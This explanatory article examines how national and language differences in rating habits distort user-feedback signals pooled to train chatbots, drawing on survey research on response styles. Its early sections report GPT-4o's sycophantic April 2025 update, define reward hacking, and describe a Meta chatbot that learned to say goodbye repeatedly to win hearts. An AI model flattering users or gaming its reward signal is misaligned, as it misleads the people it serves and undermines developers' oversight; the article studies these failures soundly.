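# Cultural and Language Differences in How People Rate, and Their Effect When Ratings Are Pooled to Train AI

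## How user ratings become a training signal

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Some judgments come from paid annotators who work from written guidelines. Others come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, leave a heart, or pick the better of two answers. A developer can combine ratings from many users, countries and languages into one dataset or reward signal and use it to train a single model for everyone.

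Pooling ratings is complicated because a rating doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. People in different countries and languages use rating scales differently, complain at different rates and send different amounts of feedback. If users in one country send fewer thumbs-up, they may be getting worse answers or they may just be stricter raters, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

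### From a rating to a reward

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model good answers, written by people or by existing models, and train it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores derive from people's judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

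A training run produces more answers than human annotators could score, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. It takes in a conversation and an answer and predicts, as a number, how people would rate that answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers use this approach because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

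Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers with high *predicted* ratings. Where the prediction is wrong, training can raise the score without improving the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Training usually combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's written rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer.

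### Thumbs, scores and comparisons

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer in one conversation. A numerical score, say from 1 to 5, also rates a single answer, but by degree. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt the rater prefers, without scoring either. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep scores only as extra information. Developers can also convert one format into another. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference between two answers on an eight-step scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred. Scores can be turned into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one.

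Reward models for comparisons usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a rater who is generous to everything and one who is hard on everything supply the same data if they choose the same responses.

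The drawback is that scores for different prompts have no common zero, so they can't be compared directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives an example. The team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, but got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts because long conversations generally scored lower.

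When users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. It has no other answer to the same prompt, or other rating from the same person, for comparison. Its estimate can therefore reflect anything that makes one user's ratings more favorable than another's, including the topic, the mood of the conversation and the rater's habits as well as the answer itself.

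In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. They took a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and labeled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting comparisons than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but every label still came from a comparison, and random deletion leaves each annotator with roughly as many acceptances as rejections. The experiment therefore had no lenient or strict raters, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from many countries would include both.

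The design of the feedback form also matters. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask users for feedback and reported hard-to-find forms, unclear wording and little thought for what users gain by answering. They excluded products without an English version and tested their own prototype on 13 eBay users in the United States, so it remains unclear how people understand such forms in other languages.

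### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a flagship model of ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

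In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It did not report the weight of the thumbs signal or the result of a training run without it, so the signal's contribution to the sycophancy is unknown.

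OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. An A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so they are poorly suited to detecting problems in a model whose training had just begun to reward good ratings.

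In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize because reinforcement learning, given several rewards, optimizes the simplest one. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings in a chat window are normally rating answers to their own prompts.

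In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the model's flattery, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, across every culture, and that "a single default can't capture every preference". Neither this statement nor OpenAI's later account breaks the feedback down by country or language. Users everywhere may have rewarded the flattery, or a few large groups may have rewarded it and shaped the model for everyone else.

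### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues document a second case, in which they chose the Love reaction as the signal. This is a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

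The team trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, using a million examples in which they had artificially raised the share with hearts to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in hearts. The team then trained three chatbots with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The larger gain is modest in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. The helpfulness score fell by roughly 4% at a weight of 0.1 and 16% at 0.3.

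The chatbot also began saying goodbye more often to everyone, although only a small minority of users send hearts. Those users like to send one at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In the most strongly optimized version, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn.

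Han and colleagues counted an answer without a heart as a negative example, which matters even more for comparing countries. If people in one country seldom send hearts, even when they are content, their conversations supply almost only negative examples. The team split its results by type of use and found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It did not split them by country or language, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

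### What developers have disclosed since

Meta was more cautious about user reactions in its later work on chat characters. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. They also built models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user would keep chatting, but judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting, which they used as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best answers became training examples.

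Nie and colleagues describe several problems with training a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the model's predictions favored wordy answers. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs widely between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict the labels well by recognizing the type of use and ignoring the quality of the answer. A conversation's language is at least as easy to recognize from its text, so the same shortcut should be available wherever languages differ in their share of thumbs-up, although Nie and colleagues report it only for types of use.

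The team's chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model scored English answers to Hindi prompts too high. Additional comparisons and corrected examples reduced the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set. Comparisons therefore protect against differences between generous and strict raters, but they don't prevent every bias toward one language. The team also used region and language as constraints when it sampled conversations for training, to keep the coverage representative.

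Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains on user behavior much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that learns from users' responses, with a new version possible every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, the opposite of the fault produced by training on Meta's thumbs ratings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* describes a milder use of user behavior. It continuously trains a router, which chooses the model that answers a question, on signals such as when users switch models and how often they prefer responses.

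Rewarding a behavior for one group of users can also change the responses other users get. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of goblins in metaphors to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting behind only 2.5% of its responses. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. That reward was not user feedback, but a habit rewarded in one country's conversations could spread to other countries in the same way.

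### Five reasons why two groups' ratings can differ

Suppose a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons operates in two countries, and 80% of its ratings are positive in country A and 60% in country B. At least five things could explain the difference.

1. The two groups received different quality. The model handles B's language less well and gets more facts wrong in it. Given answers as good as those in A, people in B would have clicked thumbs-up 80% of the time too.

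2. They want different things. The answers are equally accurate in both countries and come in the same chatty tone. Most people in A enjoy it, while many in B would rather have something short and formal.

3. They use the scale differently. People in both countries are equally satisfied, but in A an adequate answer earns a thumbs-up and in B only an impressive one does. Survey researchers call this a response style, a tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way regardless of what one is rating.

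4. Different people choose to rate. Say that 7,000 of every 10,000 answers satisfy the user in both countries, and that dissatisfied users rate 7% of the time in both, which makes 210 thumbs-down. In A satisfied users rate 12% of the time and leave 840 thumbs-up, or 80% of all ratings. In B they rate 4.5% of the time and leave 315, or 60%.

5. One group sends more ratings. This need not change either percentage, but it changes what the pool looks like. With equal numbers of ratings, 70% of the pool is positive; if A sends nine times as many as B, 78% is, and B has all but vanished from the average. Where silence counts as a negative, as with Meta's hearts, a lower feedback rate also drags down a country's own score.

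Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can affect another, as in the fourth example, where country A ends up with twice as many ratings as B from the same number of answers. They also require different fixes. Poor answers in B's language call for better training in that language, while a difference in taste calls for different answers there. If B's raters are just stricter, the answers don't need to change. If the cause is who rates or how often they rate, the developer has to correct the sample before drawing any conclusion about the chatbot.

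## Response styles and how they differ between countries

Survey researchers have long known that some people rate more strictly than others. They usually use the Likert scale, a row of options running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and psychologists have written about biases in the use of such scales since the 1940s. If people in one country choose "strongly agree" more often than people elsewhere on pensions, religion, advertising and housework alike, a habit of choosing the end of the scale is a more likely explanation than stronger opinions about everything.

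### Four styles and how researchers measure them

Some people choose the end points of a scale more often than others who hold the same opinion, which is called extreme responding. Midpoint responding is the same tendency toward the middle of the scale. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or answer positively whatever the question says, and disacquiescence is a tendency to disagree or answer negatively whatever it says.

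Researchers measure extreme responding by counting how often a person picks an end point across many unrelated questions. One "strongly agree" on pensions may reflect a strong view about pensions, but no single opinion explains end-point answers on twenty different topics. Researchers measure midpoint responding the same way, by counting how often a person picks the middle option. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013), a review of the field, recommends five questions for each style in an ordinary survey and 10 to 14 in a study of the styles themselves.

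Acquiescence is harder to measure because people may agree sincerely. The usual solution is to include statements that contradict each other, such as "Taxes are too high" and "Taxes are too low". Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, counted how often people agreed with both statements in pairs of this kind. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, used an index that doesn't need matched pairs, only some statements worded in each direction:

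$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_P - d_P}{n_P} + \frac{a_N - d_N}{n_N}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of statements a person agrees with, $d$ the number they disagree with and $n$ the total, counted separately for positively worded statements ($P$) and negatively worded ones ($N$). Someone who agrees with every positive statement and disagrees with every negative one scores 0, because the two halves cancel. If someone agrees with seven of ten positive statements and disagrees with two, then agrees with four of ten negative statements and disagrees with five, the halves are 0.5 and −0.1, and the index is their average, 0.2. A person who agreed with everything would score 1.

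None of these measures is perfect. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas point out that people sometimes misread a reversed statement, which looks like acquiescence in the data. They also describe two measurement methods that agreed fairly well on who was an extreme responder but hardly at all on who was acquiescent. Other evidence suggests that the styles are real habits. People's styles stay fairly stable over a year or more, and Henninger and Plieninger (2020) found in *Different Styles, Different Times* that people answer faster when the answer fits their usual style.

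Chatbot feedback lacks the data these indices need to separate a user's rating style from the quality of the answers. A user rates answers from one chatbot, so a run of top ratings may just mean that the chatbot is good, and there is no opposite question to check it against. The German social-science institute GESIS similarly counts answers above the midpoint as acquiescence only on agree–disagree scales. Most of what researchers know about national styles therefore comes from questionnaires, and applying it to thumbs-up buttons requires assuming that people respond to both in the same way.

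### What each style does to an average

Suppose 100 people rate something from 1 to 5. Ten choose 1, 20 choose 2, 20 choose 3, 30 choose 4 and 20 choose 5, so their mean rating is 3.30. The table compares this group with three other groups of 100 who hold the same opinions but use the scale differently.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Share choosing 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
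| Original group | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| Avoids the end points | 5 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 3.25 | 50% |
| Prefers the midpoint | 10 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 3.25 | 35% |
| Acquiescent | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 3.70 | 60% |

In the group that avoids the end points, half of the people at each end move one point inward. Five ratings rise and ten fall, so the mean drops by only 0.05, to 3.25, but the number of top scores halves. In the group that prefers the midpoint, half of those at 2 and 4 move to 3. The mean is again 3.25, but the number of top scores doesn't change and the share at 4 or 5 is much smaller.

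In the acquiescent group, half of the people at each point from 1 to 4 have moved up one point. All of them moved in the same direction, so no moves cancel out and the mean rises by 0.40. More people moved here than in the group that avoids the end points (40 instead of 15), but even 15 people moving up would have raised the mean by 0.15, three times that group's drop.

The harm a response style does therefore depends on how a developer summarizes the ratings. A developer who counts only 5s as positive would think the group avoiding the end points was half as satisfied as the original group, while one who counts 4s and 5s would see no difference.

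The mean changed little here partly because the original ratings were spread across the scale. Suppose instead that 4, 6, 10, 20 and 60 people choose points 1 to 5, giving a mean of 4.26. If half the people at each end move one point inward, two ratings rise and 30 fall, and the mean drops to 3.98. When raters avoid the end points, a popular product's mean falls much more than a mediocre one's.

### What the surveys found

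Horler and Yamazaki (1986) found that Japanese respondents gave about twice as many "undecided" answers as American respondents. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, studied 5,162 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States, using 57 seven-point questions about school, ability and values. On average, Japanese students chose the midpoint on 17.0 questions, Taiwanese students on 15.0, Canadians on 12.7 and Americans on 11.7. Americans chose an end point on 15.0 questions, while Canadians were close to the Japanese and Taiwanese students, with all three groups averaging between 12.4 and 13.0.

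Chen and colleagues also tested whether response style had distorted the comparison of average answers. They first merged the three options on each side of the midpoint, which removes any difference between mild and extreme answers, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. The Japanese and American averages differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions before these changes, on 46 after the first, and on 47 after both. Most of the gaps between East Asian and North American students were too large for style to explain. Style mattered more between Canada and the United States, where the original gaps were smaller and the number of significant differences fell by at least a third.

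Response styles can distort correlations even when they leave averages intact. Baumgartner and Steenkamp, in *Response styles in marketing research* (2001), examined five response styles in large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that the correlation between caring about health and being ethnocentric fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after correction for response style. The more plausible correlation between caring about health and caring about quality fell from 0.40 to 0.20. A tendency to agree or disagree across questions can make unrelated attitudes seem connected, which is a concern for reward models because they learn what goes along with high ratings.

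Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022) summarizes her 2006 study of 26 countries. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America, with France in between. Eastern Europe had no common pattern. Russians and Poles disagreed often and rarely chose the midpoint, whereas Bulgarians and Lithuanians disagreed less and chose the midpoint more. Of all 26 countries, Japan's respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often.

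A market-research experiment supports the result for Japan. In *Lost in translation?*, Courtright and Pashupati report on a survey of 20,000 people in ten countries, run by their employer, the panel company Research Now. Brazilians and Mexicans gave the most extreme answers, followed by Indians, Russians and Chinese. Japanese respondents gave significantly fewer extreme answers and significantly more midpoint answers.

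The broadest sample of cultures comes from Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (2016). They surveyed 7,122 adults in 33 nations, divided into 55 cultural groups by region, religion, ethnicity or status. Participants answered 19 agree–disagree questions on a six-point scale and chose an end point of the scale on an average of 5.4 questions. The average was 3.0 and 3.8 in the two Japanese groups, 7.5 and 8.0 in two Lebanese groups, and 8.5, the highest, among the Damara of Namibia. The researchers recruited convenience samples through social networks, community groups and students' relatives. Many groups also had only 70 to 150 members, so small differences between groups mean little.

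The studies' results are much less consistent for some other countries. Chinese respondents were among the more extreme in Courtright and Pashupati's survey, rarely chose the end points in Harzing's, and were slightly below average on Smith and colleagues' agree–disagree questions. Malaysians gave many extreme answers in Harzing's study and very few in Smith and colleagues', though acquiescence was high in both. A developer who based a correction for China or Malaysia on one of these studies could easily adjust ratings in the wrong direction.

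### One general style?

Some researchers think the separate styles reflect a single tendency, with people at one end amplifying their answers and people at the other moderating them. He, van de Vijver and colleagues found such a general style in eight multi-country surveys, both among individuals and among country averages (*Toward a unification of acquiescent, extreme, and midpoint response styles*, 2014).

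He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, then looked for it in answers to factual questions, such as how often people read financial statements or use spreadsheets. They used data on 152,514 adults in 22 countries from an international survey of adult skills. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures the most variation. Extreme responding counted positively (0.81), while midpoint responding (−0.78) and acquiescence (−0.60) counted negatively. The combination captured 51% of the variation in the three styles, and the rest was specific to one style or another.

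Italy scored highest on the general style (0.54), followed by Russia (0.45) and Spain (0.43). Finland scored lowest (−0.55), with Sweden and Norway next (both −0.39). This fits earlier evidence that people in Mediterranean countries give more extreme answers than people farther north. Japan (0.03) and the United States (−0.01) scored almost the same, although they differ clearly in attitude surveys. Japanese respondents' preference for the midpoint may be weaker when they report facts about their lives.

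The factual questions in this study are also a problem, because "never" is an end point of the scale and the correct answer for someone whose job involves no spreadsheets or algebra. He and van de Vijver measured acquiescence by how often people said yes to questions that included whether they had attended seminars or had paid work, and a yes can also be correct. Some of what looks like a national style may therefore reflect differences in jobs and education. The country averages for extreme responding correlated at 0.51 with averages from mainly attitudinal surveys, which He, Bartram and colleagues calculated in *Response Styles and Personality Traits* (2014), so they partly reflect response style. The correlations for midpoint responding (0.38) and acquiescence (0.32) were too weak to be statistically significant with only 21 countries.

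Smith and colleagues' results don't fit a single general style very well either. Acquiescence and extreme responding were unrelated on their agree–disagree questions, but on another type of question, people high in one were also high in the other. It is safer to treat the styles separately, especially since they affect an average so differently.

### Why countries differ

Most explanations use the cultural dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Individualism is how far a society expects people to look after themselves instead of relying on a close group. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. Masculinity, in Hofstede's terms, means valuing assertiveness and competition over modesty and care.

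Each dimension suggests a prediction. People who value harmony within their group might agree with a questionnaire out of politeness, while individualists might express their opinions more forcefully. Respect for authority could also encourage agreement. People who dislike ambiguity might prefer a clear "strongly agree" to a vague "somewhat agree". The table compares these predictions with the results of three studies. The numbers are correlations across countries, each the median over eight surveys.

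| Country characteristic | Johnson and colleagues | Van Dijk and colleagues | Harzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquiescence** | | | |
| Higher individualism | Lower | Lower (−0.55) | Lower |
| Higher power distance | Lower | Slightly higher (0.25) | Higher |
| Higher uncertainty avoidance | Lower | Higher (0.37) | Higher |
| **Extreme responding** | | | |
| Higher individualism | No relation | Slightly lower (−0.29) | Lower, at the positive end |
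| Higher power distance | Higher | No relation (0.06) | Higher, at the positive end |
| Higher uncertainty avoidance | None reported | Higher (0.64) | Higher, at the positive end |

The most consistent result is that people in less individualist countries agree more with questionnaire statements, a tendency called acquiescence. Smith and colleagues compared different parts of collectivism, the opposite of individualism. They found that acquiescence was higher in cultures that emphasized harmony, openness to influence and similarity to others, but not in those that emphasized close connection to other people. This fits the idea that people agree partly out of politeness.

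The evidence linking individualism to extreme responding is much weaker. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study of managers in 38 nations that found more extreme responding in individualist countries, while the table shows no relation or the opposite one. Chen and colleagues found that students who endorsed individualism more strongly chose more end points, with correlations of 0.21 in Japan, 0.23 in Taiwan and 0.24 in the United States. But they measured individualism with rating scales too, and the average student scored above the midpoint. A habit of choosing end points would therefore tend to raise a student's individualism score, and this alone could have produced some of the correlation.

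Uncertainty avoidance is a better candidate for explaining extreme responding. Its correlation of 0.64 was the largest in Van Dijk and colleagues' analysis, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite another large study that found a positive relation. However, Johnson and colleagues found that uncertainty avoidance has a negative effect on acquiescence, while the other two studies found a positive one. Findings on power distance also conflict.

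Some of these contradictions probably arise because the studies covered few countries. Johnson and colleagues analyzed about 18,000 employees, but they measured extreme responding in 19 nations and acquiescence in only ten. Ten nations are far too few to separate the effects of four cultural dimensions and national income, however many employees answered in each. Van Dijk and colleagues' correlations are based on between 4 and 27 countries. Results also depend on which cultural scores researchers use. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that some of Harzing's results changed direction or lost significance when she replaced Hofstede's scores with those from GLOBE, a later study of culture and leadership. Hofstede's scores are also old, and Yi argues in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* that they need to be tested again because of the social and economic change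 since they were collected.

Economic development is a simpler explanation for acquiescence. In Van Dijk and colleagues' data, acquiescence correlated at −0.48 with a country's affluence and at −0.52 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Johnson and colleagues also found more acquiescence in countries with a lower national product. But richer countries tend to be more individualist, so these studies can't establish whether wealth or culture is responsible. Extreme responding was uncorrelated with affluence.

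Education is also linked to response style within countries. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, most studies find that less educated people are more acquiescent and more extreme, although two found no effect on extreme responding. In He and van de Vijver's study, low literacy and low education were the best predictors of an amplified style, while national development was borderline significant and individualism had no significant effect. The factual questions probably exaggerate the role of education, since less educated people are more likely to have jobs in which "never" is the right answer. Still, if education shapes response style, two countries' chatbot ratings could differ because mostly graduates use the chatbot in one and a wider public uses it in the other.

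### How the question changes the style

Questionnaire designers can reduce extreme responding by offering more options. In their ten-country survey, Courtright and Pashupati randomly gave about 500 people in each country a scale with 4, 5, 7 or 10 points. The 7- and 10-point scales reduced extreme responding, midpoint responding and acquiescence. On 5-point scales, labeling every option instead of just the ends also helped. In a later study, Harzing found that moving from five to seven points reduced extreme and midpoint responding but had little effect on differences in acquiescence. Asking people to rank the options removed both problems.

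Part of the improvement on longer scales comes from having more options. Someone answering at random would choose an end point 40% of the time on a 5-point scale, 29% on a 7-point scale and 20% on a 10-point scale, so a drop in end-point answers doesn't prove that people are less inclined to exaggerate. Scales with 4 or 10 points also have no exact middle to choose.

Response styles also depend on how a survey is given. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report more acquiescence and extreme responding, and less midpoint responding, in telephone surveys than in face-to-face, paper or web surveys. They also report that people agree more when they are under mental strain, and that answering in a second language makes their answers less extreme. Courtright and Pashupati found that, in the United States, sliders on mobile phones produced more extreme answers and fewer midpoint answers.

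The topic of a question can matter as much as its layout. Van Dijk and colleagues compared the same 16 countries on five subjects, and the average acquiescence index ranged from 0.07 for questions about government to 0.20 for questions about social inequality. Differences between countries accounted for 23% of the variation in acquiescence for questions about family, but only 4% for those about government. The researchers suggest that people show more of their national style on subjects that matter to them personally. Their evidence is weak, because they judged personal relevance from the ratings of 41 Dutch people. Those people also rated social inequality the most relevant subject, yet it had one of the smallest country differences in acquiescence.

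Smith and colleagues had the same people answer agree–disagree questions and rate how similar they were to 21 people described in short portraits. Extreme responding carried over well between the two formats, with a correlation of 0.53 among individuals and 0.83 among the averages of the 55 groups. Acquiescence hardly carried over, with correlations of −0.01 among individuals and 0.11 among group averages. A group that tends to agree with statements doesn't necessarily tend to rate the people in the portraits as similar to themselves.

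Acquiescence seems to be more stable when the format stays the same. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of large agree–disagree surveys in which countries' acquiescence levels correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, even though the questions and samples differed. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross‐national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) also found that national differences in response style changed with the wording, scale type and response options, and that they distorted comparisons between countries inconsistently.

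This makes it risky to apply a country's questionnaire score to chatbot ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons offer only the two end points, so people who would have chosen 3 out of 5 must either pick a side or leave no rating. A national preference for the midpoint could then appear as a lower feedback rate, which the usual indices of response style would miss.

### Differences within a country

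Most of the variation in response style is between people in the same country. In Smith and colleagues' study, differences between the 55 cultural groups accounted for 25% to 28% of the variation in each style. Van Dijk and colleagues found an average of 12% between countries. He and van de Vijver found only 6%, but their 22 countries were mostly wealthy, which probably made the national differences smaller.

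Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which Hofstede's dimensions explained about 59% of the differences in extreme responding between countries. This is a much smaller share of the total variation, about 15% if a quarter of all variation lies between countries and less than 4% if only 6% does.

A rater's country is therefore a poor guide to how that person uses a scale. National tendencies are easier to detect in the averages of large samples, where individual differences largely cancel out. With 6% of the variation between countries, a typical country's average differs from the overall average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chance error in the average of 1,000 people is about 0.03 standard deviations, eight times smaller. A chatbot company with millions of ratings from each country would see even slight national styles clearly, and could mistake them for differences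 in satisfaction.

A national average can also hide large differences between groups. Harzing found that Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, and generally fell between Malays and respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong. In Smith and colleagues' most striking example, Peru, rural and urban participants both answered in Spanish, but rural participants chose an end point on an average of 6.9 of the 19 questions and urban participants on 1.7, the lowest average of all 55 groups. The samples had only 68 and 76 people, so the true gap may be smaller, but a single correction for Peru would have been badly wrong for both groups.

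## The language in which people rate

Peru's rural and urban participants shared a language, but in most comparisons between countries, such as Japan and the United States, respondents differ in both their culture and the language of the scale they read. To measure the effect of language alone, researchers have to give similar people the same questions in different languages.

### Bilinguals who answer in English

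Some researchers give bilingual people the same questionnaire twice, once in each language. Others split a bilingual group in two and give each half one version. Harzing (2004) reviews both kinds of study in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* and finds mixed results. Two of the five studies that gave people both versions found that answers changed with the language, and three found no difference, perhaps because people remembered their first answers. Two of the three studies with split groups found differences, although in one of those two the groups may also have differed in age or job. Answers about cultural values generally changed with the language, while answers about more neutral topics did not.

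Harzing then ran a much larger test, reported in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (2005), with 3,419 students in 24 countries, none of them mainly English-speaking. Half answered in English and half in their native language, and they couldn't choose which. On 64 of the 68 questions, answers differed less between countries in English than in the native languages, and the reduction was statistically significant on 58.

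Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, estimated how much answering in English reduces the differences between countries, using data from 16 countries. The F-value, which compares the variation between countries with the variation within them, was 46% lower in English on a 5-point scale and 32% lower on a 7-point scale. F-values grow with the square of the differences, so the typical gap between countries shrank by less, roughly a quarter on the 5-point scale and a little under a fifth on the 7-point scale. The 5-point answers came from the 2005 project, so only the 7-point answers, from 1,714 business students, are new evidence. The two samples also differed in age and work experience, so it is hard to tell whether the longer scale caused the smaller effect.

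One explanation for midpoint answers in a foreign language is that people aren't sure enough of the wording to answer decisively. Harzing's 26-country study supports this. People gave more midpoint answers and fewer extreme ones when the questionnaire was in English rather than their native language, and those with better English chose the midpoint less often.

The other explanation is cultural accommodation, in which people unconsciously adopt some of the attitudes that go with the language they are using. If so, the opinions they report change, as well as their use of the scale. Harzing's 2004 analysis of the first 14 countries in the same project offers some evidence for this. She rescaled each person's answers within each topic to a common average and spread, which should remove most of the effect of a habit such as preferring the midpoint. The English and native-language versions still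 differed significantly in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values and 16 of 34 on the ideal job, but only 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a course. Chance would produce about one significant difference in 20 comparisons. A preference for the midpoint can't easily explain so many differences, but imperfect translations of the questions could.

### Emotional words in a second language

In *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research*, De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011) ran nine experiments with more than 1,000 people and found that they reported more intense emotions when the scale was in their second language. The researchers suggest that a word such as "happy" feels weaker in a language in which a person has fewer emotional memories. People judge their feelings against the words at the ends of the scale, so a weaker word makes the same feeling seem stronger.

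In Brussels, 120 people who spoke Dutch, French and English tasted a chocolate and rated their emotional reactions, such as how happy, joyful or excited it made them. Their average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.02 in their native language and 3.36 in their second. Half were native speakers of Dutch and half of French, and the effect didn't depend on which. This rules out the explanation that one language had stronger words than the other.

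In another experiment, 61 Dutch students watched a wordless animated film and rated ten emotions in it from 0 to 6. Their ratings averaged 3.43 on Dutch scales and 3.95 on English ones. A separate group judged how much stronger each emotion word felt in Dutch than in English. The gap between Dutch and English ratings tended to be larger for emotions where this difference in strength was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the ten.

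The effect disappeared when the wording was less emotional. Students rated a picture of an armchair on two scales, one from "I hate it" (−4) to "I love it" (+4) and one from "poorly made" to "well made". On the love–hate scale, the average distance from the midpoint was 1.39 in Dutch and 2.03 in English. On the quality scale, it was 1.75 in Dutch and 1.68 in English, a difference well within chance. Labeling every point instead of just the ends made no difference. Removing the emotional word from the scale made no difference either, as long as the word stayed in the question. When students rated how happy an experimental session had made them, on a scale from "not at all" (0) to "very" (6), they averaged 3.51 in Dutch and 4.35 in English.

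### Why the results seem to conflict

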